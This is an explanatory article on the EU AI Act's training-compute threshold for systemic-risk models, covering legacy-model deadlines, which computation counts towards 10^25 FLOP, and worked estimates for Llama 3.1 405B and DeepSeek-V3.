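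There are decent arguments on the other side. The guidelines define a large pre-training run by its amount of data and its purpose of building general capabilities, and they do not require the developer to start from scratch. If they did, a provider could train an old model on more data than it first used, make it much more capable and still claim the old release date. The guidelines' annex on counting compute refers to models that a developer creates from existing weights, and a recital of the Act recognises that developers may modify or fine-tune models into new ones. Courts also tend to read transitional exceptions narrowly.

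The comparison with third parties supports both sides. The European Commission expects a modification that uses more than a third of the original compute to change a model significantly, which should be true whoever does the training. But the Commission makes third parties responsible partly because the original provider cannot foresee how their changes will affect the model's systemic risk. When the original provider does the training itself, it already has to assess that risk.

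The provider's argument is the better one for a modest continuation of training, such as the one DeepSeek describes for V3.1, but it looks weak for a training run that rivals the original in size. One third of the original compute is a sensible warning threshold, though it applies only by analogy. A provider that expects to exceed it should ask the AI Office or treat the result as a new model.

Until August 2027, a provider can release a much-improved version without first meeting the duties if it counts as a version of a legacy model rather than a new model. From then on, legacy models have the same duties as new ones, so providers will have less incentive to extend an old training run. The distinction will matter mainly for documentation and for adding up compute.

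### Must a provider notify a legacy model now?

The two-week notification rule in Article 52(1) does not suit legacy models well, because those trained with more than 10^25 FLOP met the threshold before the duty to notify existed. Without Article 111(3), the rule would have required notification by about 16 August 2025.

The case for waiting until 2027 to notify starts from Article 111(3), which covers the obligations in the Act without singling any out, and notification is one of them. The European Commission's instructions fit this reading. It asked for notifications within two weeks of 2 August 2025 from providers that had trained, were training or planned to train systemic-risk models for release after that date. Its *General FAQ* likewise describes the immediate duty as one for models "to be placed on the EU market". If the Commission had wanted immediate notification of Llama 3.1 405B,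 it could have asked for it in either place.

The contrary argument is that notification is part of classification, which Article 111(3) does not postpone. The Commission has been able to classify models since August 2025, and the guidelines make no exception for older ones. Notification is also the easiest duty to meet, and the AI Office can hardly prepare to supervise a model from August 2027 if it first hears of the model then. A provider that must "take the necessary steps" by a deadline could reasonably start with notification.

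The better reading seems to be that legacy providers can wait to notify, because Article 111(3) does not distinguish between light and burdensome duties and the Commission has not asked these providers to notify early. This reading is less certain for a legacy model that crosses 10^25 FLOP through training done after August 2025. The lifecycle rule still gives that model the later deadline, but its provider chose to do the extra training when the notification rule was already in force.

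The exact deadline is also slightly uncertain. The Act requires compliance by 2 August 2027, but the European Commission states in its FAQ that the Act will apply to older models from that date. Under the Commission's wording, a provider might claim another two weeks to notify. The wording of the Act prevails, so 2 August is the safe deadline.

Timing may also affect whether a provider can get its model out of the class. When it notifies the European Commission, a provider may argue that its model lacks high-impact capabilities, and the Commission compares the model with the most advanced ones at that time. A model from 2024 will look weaker beside the leading models of 2027 than it did beside those of 2025, so its provider has a reason to wait. But a provider that notifies on the last day must comply in full until the Commission accepts its argument, so one that wants a decision before the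 duties begin will have to notify earlier in 2027.

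## Which computation counts towards 10^25

Whether a provider has systemic-risk duties usually depends on the model's cumulative training compute. Article 51(2) refers only to the cumulative computation used for a model's training. Developers also use a lot of computation to generate training data, test unfinished versions and run experiments that they later abandon, and some of this counts towards the total.

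Under Recital 111 of the AI Act, the total includes compute used for activities that are intended to make the model more capable "prior to deployment". The recital's examples are pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data. The European Commission's general rule, set out in an annex to its guidelines, is that providers should count all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities. The Commission gives no complete list because methods change too fast, and it warns that its examples of what to leave out may also change.

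For models outside the systemic-risk class, the same annex uses "training compute" more narrowly, to mean only the compute that directly updates the parameters. A developer's published figure may therefore be correct under that definition but too low to compare with 10^25.

### What counts

Pre-training is the largest item for most models, and all of it counts.

Fine-tuning counts too, whatever its purpose. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests updates its parameters just as training it to write better code does. Fine-tuning used to add little to the total. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele et al., 2025) estimated that fine-tuning Llama 3.1 405B on example answers took about 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP, roughly 1% of its pre-training compute. The paper is one of six studies by outside experts that the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, published in October 2025.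 The experts' work informed the guidelines, but the Commission did not adopt their proposal to let providers skip detailed tracking of smaller activities that together used less than 20% of the total.

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems, a checking program or another model scores the attempts, and the developer updates the parameters to favour whatever scored well. The European Commission's rules cover both the updates and the attempts, though they do not mention reinforcement learning by name. The updates are covered because they change the parameters. The attempts are text that the model generates for its own training, so they count as synthetic data unless the developer publishes them.

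Counting the computation used to generate attempts can greatly increase the total. Erben and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Generating each move took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP and training on it took about 10^11 FLOP, so counting only the training would miss more than 99% of the computation. AlphaGo Zero was not a general-purpose model, and the ratio is much less extreme for a language model that trains once on everything it generates, because producing a token takes about a third as much computation as training on it.

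The European Commission counts the computation used to generate synthetic data, meaning data produced by a model, if that data is not publicly accessible. This includes the computation for samples that the developer discarded. In the Commission's example, a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, and all 100 count because the developer needed them to find those 10.

Erben and colleagues recommended leaving most synthetic data out of the count. They argued that a finished dataset can train many different models, much like text written by people, and that the compute behind each usable sample varies with how strictly the developer filters. The data may also come from other companies' closed models, and one dataset they cite used 17 models, many with undisclosed compute. But they acknowledged that the recital lists synthetic data generation among the activities that count,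 and the Commission followed the recital for private data. A provider that buys a private synthetic dataset may therefore have to estimate another company's computation without having seen it.

Finally, if a provider merges several models or starts training from existing weights, the European Commission adds the compute that went into those weights. Merging two separately trained models of 6 × 10^24 FLOP each gives 1.2 × 10^25, although neither was over the threshold alone. If the two models share a base, the base should count only once, because the developer trained it only once. For example, if the base took 6 × 10^24 FLOP and each of the two specialised versions took another 10^24, the merged model counts as 8 × 10^24.

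The Commission's rule of adding up the compute of merged models can overstate what the result can do, since merging adds compute faster than capability. Erben and colleagues suggested counting only the component with the most compute. Ten models of 10^25 FLOP merged into one would then count as 10^25 FLOP, rather than 10^26 under the Commission's rule. They conceded that a developer could exploit their version by merging one large model with many slightly smaller ones. A separate test, set at a third of the original compute, determines whether a company that starts from another company's weights becomes a provider.

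### What does not count

The European Commission gives six examples of compute that a provider may leave out:

- **Public synthetic data.** The Commission's reason is that publicly accessible synthetic data may be indistinguishable from other public data.
- **Evaluation and red-teaming** (attacking the model to find its weaknesses). This covers only purely diagnostic work, so if a developer trains on the results, the exclusion probably no longer applies to them.
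- **Experiments that only taught the developer's staff something.** Failed attempts at synthetic data belong here if the developer discards the results. Rejected samples from a batch that the developer did use still count.
- **Training the teacher model in distillation.** In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher.
- **Training auxiliary models.** These include reward models, which score answers, and value functions, which estimate how promising a situation is.
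- **Recomputing activations.** To save memory, a developer can delete intermediate results during training and calculate them again later, which adds operations without improving the model.

The exclusions for teachers and auxiliary models cover only the computation used to train them. Running a teacher to generate private training data falls under the synthetic data rule. Running a reward model during training contributes to the final model's capabilities, so it appears to count under the Commission's general rule. Erben and colleagues would also count it.

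### An invented model

Suppose a developer pre-trains a model, M, with 7 × 10^24 FLOP. It then uses M to generate ten answers to each of many questions, keeps the best answer to each, and fine-tunes M on those answers. Finally, it uses reinforcement learning to improve M's reasoning. The developer keeps all the data private.

| Step | Compute (10^24 FLOP) | Running total (10^24 FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
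| Pre-training | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Writing the answers, including the nine in ten discarded | 1.0 | 8.0 |
| Fine-tuning on the answers kept | 0.3 | 8.3 |
| Reinforcement learning, M's attempts | 0.5 | 8.8 |
| Reinforcement learning, weight updates | 1.5 | 10.3 |

M finishes at 1.03 × 10^25 FLOP and is presumed to have high-impact capabilities. Its pre-training alone was 30% below the threshold.

If the developer also used 2.0 × 10^24 FLOP on failed experiments, 0.8 × 10^24 on recomputing activations, 0.1 × 10^24 on evaluation and 0.1 × 10^24 on training a reward model, its chips performed 1.33 × 10^25 operations in total. These additional operations, which add up to 3 × 10^24, do not count towards the threshold.

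The total here exceeds 10^25 only because discarded samples count. If only the answers that the developer kept had counted, it would have been 9.4 × 10^24. If the developer had published all the answers, it would have been 9.3 × 10^24, so releasing a dataset could take a model out of the systemic-risk class. Publishing only the kept answers might not be enough, because the rejected ones, still private, would leave the total at 1.02 × 10^25. The Commission does not explain how to treat such a partial release, or whether the developer must publish the data before training.

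#### The same result by distillation

Now suppose the developer also has a much stronger, unreleased model trained with 4 × 10^25 FLOP. Instead of using reinforcement learning, the developer has the stronger model write the answers, again using 1.0 × 10^24 FLOP, and fine-tunes M on them. Assume M ends up just as capable as before.

The total is now 8.3 × 10^24 FLOP, so M is below the threshold. The computation used to generate the teacher's answers counts because the answers are private, but the 4 × 10^25 FLOP used to train the teacher does not.

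Not all lawyers read the guidelines this way. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), a post on the law blog Technology's Legal Edge, counts the original model's compute towards the total for distilled and quantised (compressed) versions. This reading has some basis, because the European Commission lists distillation among the techniques a provider may use to develop a single model over its lifecycle. But the annex explicitly excludes the compute used to train the teacher, even when the teacher and the model under assessment are the same.

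The two passages are consistent if the answer depends on how the student began. M had its own large pre-training run, so it is a separate model and the exclusion applies. If the developer had instead made a smaller model by removing layers from the teacher, that model would have started from the teacher's weights, and the compute used to train them would count. A student with new weights that learns almost entirely from its teacher's outputs is harder to classify. The developer could call that training the student's own large pre-training run, but the Commission might see the student as a further version of the teacher.

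### The loophole argument

Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, describe the route that M's developer took and call the unreleased teacher "incognito". They argue more broadly that compute thresholds work only while more compute reliably means more capability. A developer that can get the same capability with less training compute can stay outside the rules without making its model any safer. They wrote before the Commission published its guidelines, which answer some of their points.

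| Technique | Possible saving in training compute, by Pistillo and Villalobos's estimate | Position under the guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy fine-tuning of a model below the threshold | None, but it could disguise a second round of training | Closed, because all of the provider's fine-tuning counts |
| Distillation and similar reuse of trained models | Up to about 10 times | Open, because the teacher's training does not count |
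| Expansion, or adding untrained parameters to a trained model | 20% to 76% | Partly closed, because both rounds of training count but nothing corrects for the saving |
| More computation for each answer | About 100 times | Open, because use after release does not count |

Pistillo and Villalobos recognised that the recital already covered fine-tuning and were unsure only whether small amounts counted. They proposed that the EU lower the threshold for expanded models to 5 × 10^24 FLOP, or to 2 × 10^24 if it wanted to be cautious, but the Commission adopted neither threshold.

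The largest disagreement is over distillation. Pistillo and Villalobos suggested either applying the systemic-risk duties to every student model whose teacher was above the threshold, or lowering the threshold to 10^24 FLOP for students. The Commission instead chose not to count the teacher's training compute, and gave no reason. One likely reason is that developers often distil from other companies' closed models and cannot know how much compute trained them. Counting the teacher's compute could also put a very small model in the systemic-risk class just because it was trained on a leading chatbot's answers.

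The evidence for a tenfold saving in compute is also weaker than it looks. Pistillo and Villalobos infer it partly from students that are about a tenth of their teacher's size, such as Orca, a 13-billion-parameter model that learned from ChatGPT and GPT-4. A smaller student takes less compute to train, but it is not necessarily as capable as its teacher. In the experimental data they plot, the best distilled models matched ordinary ones with 60% less compute. With that saving, a student trained with just under 10^25 FLOP could match a model trained from scratch with 2.5 × 10^25. That would be enough to keep some models out of the class, but it is a 2.5-fold saving rather than a tenfold one.

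Pistillo and Villalobos thought that the incognito route would depend heavily on how well regulators checked for unreleased models. But the guidelines exclude the teacher's compute even if the AI Office knows about it, so checking would not help and the remaining safeguard is designation.

### Compute spent after release

Recital 111 refers to capabilities "prior to deployment", but the European Commission's lifecycle rule expects providers to keep counting after release. Suppose M's developer releases it after fine-tuning, at 8.3 × 10^24 FLOP, and does the reinforcement learning six months later. On the Commission's approach, M counts as a systemic-risk model once the reinforcement learning takes its total past 10^25 FLOP.

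The developer would have a weak argument that the recital excludes the later training because M was deployed six months earlier. Article 51(2) covers the cumulative computation used for training and sets no end date, and a recital can help to interpret an article but cannot narrow it. The recital also says that the total "includes" the activities it describes, so other activities may count too. The recital's wording can also cover the extra training, because the developer would have finished it before deploying the improved version.

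The phrase is still useful because it excludes the computation spent on answering users. Without it, the Commission's general rule of counting everything that contributes to capabilities might seem to include that computation when a model performs better by working longer on each question.

The guidelines do not address whether a provider that trains a model on its chatbot's past replies to users must count the computation that produced them. The Commission's rule on private synthetic data would seem to cover it, because the replies are model-written text that the public cannot see. But the provider used that computation to serve customers, and the recital covers activities *intended* to enhance the model. The provider has the better argument against counting it for ordinary conversations, but a weaker one if it ran the service mainly to collect training data.

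Training that other people do on their own behalf falls outside the lifecycle, so however many people fine-tune M's public weights, their computation does not count towards 10^25 for its developer.

### Reasoning models

Reasoning models work through a problem at length before they answer. Developers build this ability largely through reinforcement learning, and the models then use more computation for each answer. Both changes make pre-training computation a less reliable indicator of capability.

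Additional computation used to produce each answer does not count towards 10^25 FLOP. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the usual computation per answer can replace about 99% of the training compute. They propose converting the excess into training compute, so that a model trained with 10^24 FLOP could count as one of 10^26. But they concede that this much computation per answer might be too expensive to offer widely, and that regulators would struggle to monitor it in mathematics and coding, where the possible savings are largest and hundreds of models could be involved. Regulators have not taken up the idea. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares existing compute-threshold rules and finds none that imposes a duty based on the computation used to run a model. Erben and colleagues would exclude this computation from the total unless the developer uses the same techniques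 during training, as AlphaGo Zero's developers did.

Reinforcement learning counts, but outsiders can rarely see how much compute it used. Published weights reveal a model's size and architecture, but not how many attempts the model made in training, how many samples its developer discarded or whether a teacher model generated the data. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that neither the EU nor the US set up an independent technical way to check reported compute or to detect developers that use distillation or fine-tuning to stay below a threshold.

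A few developers of much smaller models have published compute breakdowns, which show how much the share from each training stage can vary. *EngGPT2* (2026) reports a total of 5.7 × 10^22 FLOP, about 96% of it from pre-training. *Thomson* (2026) reports 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP for its larger model, 85% of it from continued pre-training and one stage of reinforcement learning. Continued pre-training means further training of existing weights, so the original training of those weights can account for at most 15% of the total. Anyone checking such a count needs to know who trained the starting weights, because the compute used to train them belongs in the total if it was the same provider.

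For larger models, the best-known figure for post-training's share of compute comes from DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model released in January 2025. Erben and colleagues estimate that post-training took about 20% of its total compute, but they warn that one model may not be representative. At that share, a model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP of pre-training would reach 10^25 in total. Outsiders who can estimate only pre-training should therefore treat their figure as a minimum, and should not exclude a model from the class because that figure is slightly below the threshold.

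## Estimating a released model's training compute

Few developers publish a training compute total that follows the European Commission's counting rules, and some publish no compute figure. Outsiders can often estimate the total because anyone who downloads a model can see how many parameters it has, and many developers report how much text they trained it on or how long their chips ran. The annex to the Commission's guidelines describes two methods, one that starts from the hardware and one that starts from the model's architecture. A provider may use either, or any other method that is accurate enough.

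With public data, both methods capture mostly pre-training, so an outsider's result is usually a minimum.

### From the hardware

The hardware method multiplies four quantities:

C = N × L × H × U

- C is the training compute, in FLOP.
- N is the number of chips, usually GPUs (the processors on which developers train most large models).
- L is the time for which the chips ran, in seconds.
- H is the peak speed of one chip, in FLOP per second. A provider that used several types of chip takes an average, weighted by the number of each.
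- U is the utilisation, meaning the share of peak speed that the chips achieved on average.

If the number of chips changed during training, the provider applies the formula to each period and adds the results.

Developers often report GPU hours, which equal N × L when L is in hours. In one of the Commission's examples, a developer used 370,000 GPU hours to train a language model on NVIDIA H100s, which have a peak speed of 989 trillion FLOP per second (TFLOP/s). Multiplying the GPU hours by 3,600 to get seconds, then by the peak speed and an assumed utilisation of 50%, gives about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP.

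Utilisation is the least reliable part of the estimate, because chips in a large training run spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other. *Estimation*, a methods page from the research institute Epoch AI, gives 30% to 50% as the typical range for large runs. The Commission's 50% is at the top of that range, so anyone who uses it as a default will usually overestimate the training compute.

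The word "utilisation" also has two meanings. Common monitoring tools report the share of time in which a GPU was doing any work at all, which can be close to 100% on a chip running at a third of its peak speed. The formula needs the number of operations the model requires for a training step divided by the number the chips could have performed in the same time, which is how NVIDIA calculates utilisation in its benchmarking instructions. A developer must count the model's operations to calculate this figure, so a hardware estimate that uses the developer's figure is not a fully independent check on an architecture estimate.

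### From the architecture

The architecture method counts the operations directly. The developer multiplies the number of passes that the model made through its training data by the number of operations in each pass. For some large language models, the Commission accepts a shortcut:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the total number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens (words or pieces of words). The shortcut applies to "dense" models, which use all their parameters for every token.

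The 6 is the approximate number of operations that training takes per parameter for each token. In the forward pass, the model predicts the next token, using each parameter in one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass calculates how to change the parameters to improve the prediction. It takes about four operations per parameter, twice as many as the forward pass, because, as *CWM* (2025) explains in deriving the formula, the software must calculate gradients for both the weights and their inputs. Generating text requires no backward pass, so the multiplier for generating private synthetic data is 2 instead of 6.

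A model's estimated training compute is 6 × 10^21 FLOP multiplied by its number of parameters in billions and its number of training tokens in trillions.

D counts a token every time the model trains on it. In one of the Commission's examples, a developer trained a model with 2.6 billion parameters on a dataset of 61 billion tokens, going through it 164 times. D is therefore about 10 trillion, and the estimate is 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP.

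The shortcut leaves out most of the compute used for attention, the mechanism that relates each token to the ones before it. This compute grows with the length of the text sequences used in training. According to *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), which the Commission cites for the formula, it is relatively small when the model's width is larger than a twelfth of the sequence length. Width is the length of the list of numbers that represents each token inside the model, and is usually in the thousands.

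For this condition, the Commission's footnote instead compares a twelfth of the sequence length with the number of *parameters*, a test that any model with a billion parameters easily passes. The Commission probably meant width, so someone checking a model trained on very long sequences should use the condition in the original paper.

### Llama 3.1 405B both ways

Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion training tokens for the largest Llama 3.1 model, which is dense. The architecture method gives:

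6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

Meta reports the same figure, 3.8 × 10^25. It may have used the same shortcut, though, so the figure is worth checking against an estimate based on the hardware.

Microsoft's *Meta Llama 3.1 70B*, a catalogue page that reproduces Meta's model card, gives a training time of 30.84 million H100 hours (1.11 × 10^11 chip-seconds) for the 405B model. At a peak speed of 989 TFLOP/s, the chips could have performed 1.1 × 10^26 operations in that time. At 50% utilisation, they would have performed about 5.5 × 10^25, which is 45% more than the architecture method gives.

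Most of the difference comes from the assumed utilisation. Meta measured 38% to 43%, depending on the stage of training.

| Utilisation | Hardware estimate for Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|
| 100%, the physical limit | 1.1 × 10^26 |
| 50%, as in the Commission's examples | 5.5 × 10^25 |
| 43%, the highest Meta reported | 4.7 × 10^25 |
| 38%, the lowest Meta reported | 4.2 × 10^25 |
| 34.5%, which closes the gap | 3.8 × 10^25 |

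Lost time probably explains some of the remaining difference. Meta reported 466 interruptions in 54 days of pre-training, and effective training time of just over 90%. If the reported GPU hours include the interruptions, a utilisation of 41% while the chips were working becomes about 37% overall, which lowers the hardware estimate to about 4.1 × 10^25 FLOP.

The architecture estimate is also slightly low because it omits some attention compute. Meta trained mostly on sequences of 8,192 tokens, and with a width of 16,384 the omitted compute is only about 4%. But Meta then used about 800 billion tokens to extend the model to sequences of up to 128,000 tokens. At that length, attention adds roughly two-thirds to the compute per token. If those tokens were in addition to the 15.6 trillion, they added between 2 × 10^24 and 3 × 10^24 FLOP.

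Two other companies' figures for the same architecture support an estimate of about 4 × 10^25 operations. NVIDIA counts 2.17 × 10^16 operations for each sequence of 8,192 tokens, which comes to 4.1 × 10^25 over Meta's training run. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, by DeepSeek engineers Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025), reports 2,448 billion operations per token for training a 405B Llama model, assuming shorter sequences, which comes to 3.8 × 10^25 over the same run.

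Hardware estimates also often come out too high because GPU hours include time spent recomputing activations, which does not count towards the threshold. *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (2021) describes recomputation as an additional forward pass, so it can raise the operations per parameter from six to eight. Meta avoided the technique when it trained on sequences of 8,192 tokens, so recomputation explains little or nothing here.

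### The 30% margin

The European Commission lets a provider use any estimation method that, in the provider's best judgement, is accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. The provider must document its method, assumptions and uncertainties. The Commission allows this margin because precise figures can be hard to obtain, especially before training has finished.

The two Llama estimates show how wide this margin is. A report of 5.5 × 10^25 would be acceptable if the true figure were 4.1 × 10^25, but would just miss the margin if it were 3.8 × 10^25, since 30% less than 5.5 is 3.85. The difference doesn't affect the classification of Meta's model, which is far above 10^25 either way.

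A provider that reports 8 × 10^24 FLOP could have used as much as 1.04 × 10^25 and still be within the margin. For any estimate between about 7.7 × 10^24 and 1.4 × 10^25, the margin includes values on both sides of the threshold, and the guidelines do not explain whether the model then counts as above or below it.

The margin is best understood as a tolerance for honest error. A provider whose best estimate is 1.2 × 10^25 could not subtract 30% and report 8.4 × 10^24, because it would believe the lower figure was wrong. A provider with a careful estimate of 9 × 10^24 seems entitled to treat its model as below the threshold, but a small amount of further training could put it over. The provider would also need convincing documentation if the AI Office later arrived at a higher number.

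### DeepSeek-V3 and the parameter trap

DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model. Much of its network consists of separate blocks called experts, and the model sends each token to only a few of them. DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives 671 billion parameters in total, 37 billion active parameters for each token and 14.8 trillion tokens of pre-training. The choice of parameter count decides the result:

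- With active parameters: 6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.
- With all parameters: 6 × (671 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 6.0 × 10^25 FLOP.

The second result is 18 times too high, which puts the model on the wrong side of the threshold. An expert's parameters add to the computation only for the tokens that expert receives.

The Commission's shortcut applies only to some dense models. For other models, the general rule is to count the operations in each pass, which depend on the number of active parameters. It is easy to use the total by mistake, because the Commission defines P as the total number of parameters. Researchers also normally count only active parameters. Epoch AI counts only the active experts, and *ÜberWeb* (2026) does the same when comparing the training compute of open models.

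Zhao and colleagues at DeepSeek give a more exact count of about 250 billion operations per token for training V3, compared with 222 billion from the shortcut. The difference presumably comes from attention and other operations that the shortcut omits. Over 14.8 trillion tokens, their figure gives 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP.

#### The hardware cross-check

DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s, a version of the H100 that NVIDIA made for the Chinese market, with slower connections between chips but the same peak speed in the number formats that matter here. The company reports 2.788 million GPU hours: 2.664 million for pre-training, 119,000 for extending the model to longer texts and 5,000 for post-training.

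At 989 TFLOP/s, the chips could have performed at most 9.5 × 10^24 operations during pre-training. Utilisation would therefore be 35% using the shortcut's 3.3 × 10^24, or 39% using the more exact 3.7 × 10^24. Both are ordinary for a large run and close to the values for Llama. The false result of 6.0 × 10^25 would have required the chips to run at more than six times that peak speed.

This check works for any mixture-of-experts model whose developer reports GPU hours, and it does not require guessing the utilisation. If an architecture estimate is higher than the chips' physical limit, one of the inputs is wrong.

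The reported 2.788 million hours exclude earlier research and experiments on the architecture, algorithms and data. Such work generally does not count towards the threshold either, so the figure is fairly close to the total to which the threshold applies. However, DeepSeek trained V3 partly on the outputs of its R1 reasoning models, and the figure may omit the compute used to generate them, which does count. The breakdown has no separate line for it.

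### Number formats

Developers commonly train models in BF16, a format that stores each number in 16 bits. FP8 uses 8 bits, so it is less precise but about twice as fast on the H100. NVIDIA gives that chip's peak speed as 989 TFLOP/s in BF16 and 1,979 TFLOP/s in FP8.

The European Commission counts all operations equally, whatever their number format. Training in FP8 therefore saves a developer time and money but does not reduce the compute counted under the Act. Epoch AI does not adjust for number format either, so its figures are comparable with the Commission's in this respect.

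The format still affects the hardware estimate, because H is different for each one. DeepSeek used FP8 for some calculations and higher precision for others. Someone who assumes that V3 was trained entirely in FP8 might apply the peak of 1,979 TFLOP/s and the usual 50% utilisation to all 2.788 million hours. This gives 9.9 × 10^24, which is just below the threshold and about three times the figure from the architecture.

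An estimate will be wrong if it combines the peak speed for one number format with a utilisation typical of another. DeepSeek's chips ran at about 39% of their BF16 peak, or about 19.5% of their FP8 peak. Multiplying either utilisation by its matching peak gives the same pre-training compute, 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP. Meta labels its utilisation as a BF16 figure, so estimates that borrow it should use it only with the BF16 peak.

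Training compute can be harder to estimate for old or poorly documented models. Epoch AI gives the example of MedBERT, a medical language model whose developers did not report the number format or whether they used the chip's specialised circuits for AI calculations. Those two missing details alone could change the estimate by a factor of four.

### When the developer discloses little

Epoch AI uses the developer's own compute figure if there is one. Otherwise it prefers to count operations from the architecture, because hardware estimates usually involve a guess about utilisation. When it lacks the details to count operations, it estimates compute from the hardware. If the developer has not reported the number of chips or the training time, Epoch AI may use other public information or comparable training runs.

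Sometimes even that is impossible, and Epoch AI infers the compute from how well the model performs. The procedure has four main steps:

1. Collect benchmark scores for many models whose training compute is known.
2. For each benchmark, fit a curve that relates the score to the compute.
3. Take the undisclosed model's scores and read off the compute at which a typical model would reach them.
4. Combine the results with anything known about the developer's chips.

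Epoch AI tests the curves by leaving out some of the data, and recommends fitting them to models of similar efficiency. For leading language models of 2024, it fitted the curves only to models at least roughly as efficient as the Llama 3 family.

In its analysis of compute trends in China, Epoch AI used this method for 11 models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It kept the results out of its main dataset because they were more speculative than most of its other estimates.

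Estimating training compute from benchmark scores has a serious weakness for the purposes of the AI Act, because it shows how much compute a typical developer would have needed to reach a given score, which may be very different from what the model's developer used. The estimate will be too high if the developer used an unusually efficient training method. It will also be too high if the model was distilled from another model, because the compute used to train that other model does not count. High scores are better evidence that a model has high-impact capabilities than that it crossed 10^25 FLOP.

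#### How to read the confidence grades

Epoch AI grades its estimates by the range that should contain the true value 90% of the time. "Confident" means within a factor of 3 in either direction, "Likely" within a factor of 10, and "Speculative" within a factor of about 31. Its GPT-4 estimate is Speculative because it depends on second-hand reports of the model's hardware and training time.

These ranges are much wider than the Commission's margin for providers. The table shows how far an estimate must be from 10^25 for its whole range to fall on one side of that threshold.

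| Type of estimate | Range | Wholly below 10^25 if the estimate is under | Wholly above 10^25 if the estimate is over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's own, within the Commission's margin | ±30% | 7.7 × 10^24 | 1.4 × 10^25 |
| Epoch AI, "Confident" | 3 times | 3.3 × 10^24 | 3 × 10^25 |
| Epoch AI, "Likely" | 10 times | 1 × 10^24 | 1 × 10^26 |
| Epoch AI, "Speculative" | 31 times | 3.2 × 10^23 | 3.1 × 10^26 |

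A model with a "Likely" estimate of 5 × 10^24 could therefore be well above the threshold, and one with a "Likely" estimate of 2 × 10^25 could be well below it, so neither estimate is enough to classify the model.

The grades can also overstate the uncertainty of a compute figure. Epoch AI gives the same "Confident" grade to figures reported directly by a developer, where it sees little room for error, and to estimates that depend on a guess about utilisation. A single grade also covers compute, parameter count and dataset size, and reflects whichever is least certain, so a model with well-documented compute and a secret dataset might have a poor grade. It is worth checking how Epoch AI arrived at the compute figure before relying on the grade alone.

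Epoch AI's main training compute figure includes the compute of any pretrained base model, as the Commission's total does, but Epoch AI records fine-tuning compute in a separate column. The main figure can therefore be lower than the total that counts under the Act, especially for a model trained with a lot of reinforcement learning.

### Common mistakes and how to spot them

Most errors in published estimates are mistakes of input. Working out the same model by both methods reveals many of them.

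- Using all the parameters of a mixture-of-experts model. The result implies that the chips ran faster than their peak speed, as it did for DeepSeek-V3.
- Forgetting utilisation. The hardware estimate is two to three times the architecture estimate. For Llama 3.1 405B it comes to 1.1 × 10^26.
- Taking the peak speed from one number format and the utilisation from another. The hardware estimate is wrong by a factor of about two.
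- Counting a multiplication and an addition as one operation. Some developers report compute this way, and their figures are half what 6 × P × D gives. Epoch AI doubles them.
- Using the size of the dataset when the developer trained on it several times. The architecture estimate is far too low for the reported GPU hours. In the Commission's example with 164 repetitions, it would be 164 times too low.
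- Attributing a whole family's chip time to one model. The technology site Notebookcheck gave 39.3 million GPU hours for Llama 3.1 405B, which is Meta's total for the 8B, 70B and 405B models together. At 50% utilisation, that raises the estimate from 5.5 × 10^25 to 7.0 × 10^25. Adding up the rows of Meta's table exposes the error.
- Confusing a prediction with the actual run. The same article gave 16.55 trillion training tokens, a number that Meta's scaling formula had suggested for a 402-billion-parameter model. Meta actually used 15.6 trillion. The estimate becomes 4.0 × 10^25 and no longer matches the developer's own figure.
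- Misplacing a decimal point. One of the test statements in *DeepResearchEval* (2026), a study of automated fact-checking, gave DeepSeek-V3's training time as "2,788M" GPU hours instead of 2.788 million. A human annotator accepted it and the automated checker caught it. DeepSeek's 2,048 chips would have needed about 155 years.
- Mixing up FLOP and FLOP per second. Many writers use "FLOPS" for both, and Zhao and colleagues write "GFLOPS" for operations per token. A number that describes a cluster's speed is far too small to be a training total: 16,384 H100s have a peak of about 1.6 × 10^19 FLOP per second.
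- Treating a pre-training figure as the total. The published number equals 6 × P × D almost exactly, which leaves nothing for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or private synthetic data.

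## Released models from Meta, Mistral and xAI

Meta has published a compute total for Llama 3.1 405B. Mistral and xAI have not done so for their largest open-weight models, and they have not reported the number of training tokens either. An outsider who knows only a model's active parameters can still work out how many tokens its developer would have needed to reach 10^25 FLOP:

tokens needed (trillions) ≈ 1,667 ÷ active parameters (billions)

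A model with 50 billion active parameters would reach the threshold at about 33 trillion training tokens. In 2024, Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 15.6 trillion tokens and DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion. Meta's April 2025 model card for Llama 4 lists about 40 trillion for one model. A model that would reach the threshold at 14 trillion tokens could therefore have crossed it in an ordinary large run, while one that would need 100 trillion almost certainly did not. A model that would need between 30 and 40 trillion may or may not have crossed it.

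The true crossing point is usually lower, because the formula leaves out attention and some other operations, which add about 13% for DeepSeek-V3. It also leaves out all post-training, which may be a fifth of the total for DeepSeek-R1.

| Model | Active parameters (billions) | Tokens needed (trillions) | Tokens reported (trillions) | Side of the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 | 4 | 15.6 | Above |
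| Llama 3.1 70B | 70 | 24 | About 15 | Below |
| Llama 4 Scout | 17 | 98 | About 40 | Probably below |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 17 | 98 | About 22 | Probably below |
| Muse Glimmer | 30 | 56 | None | Probably below |
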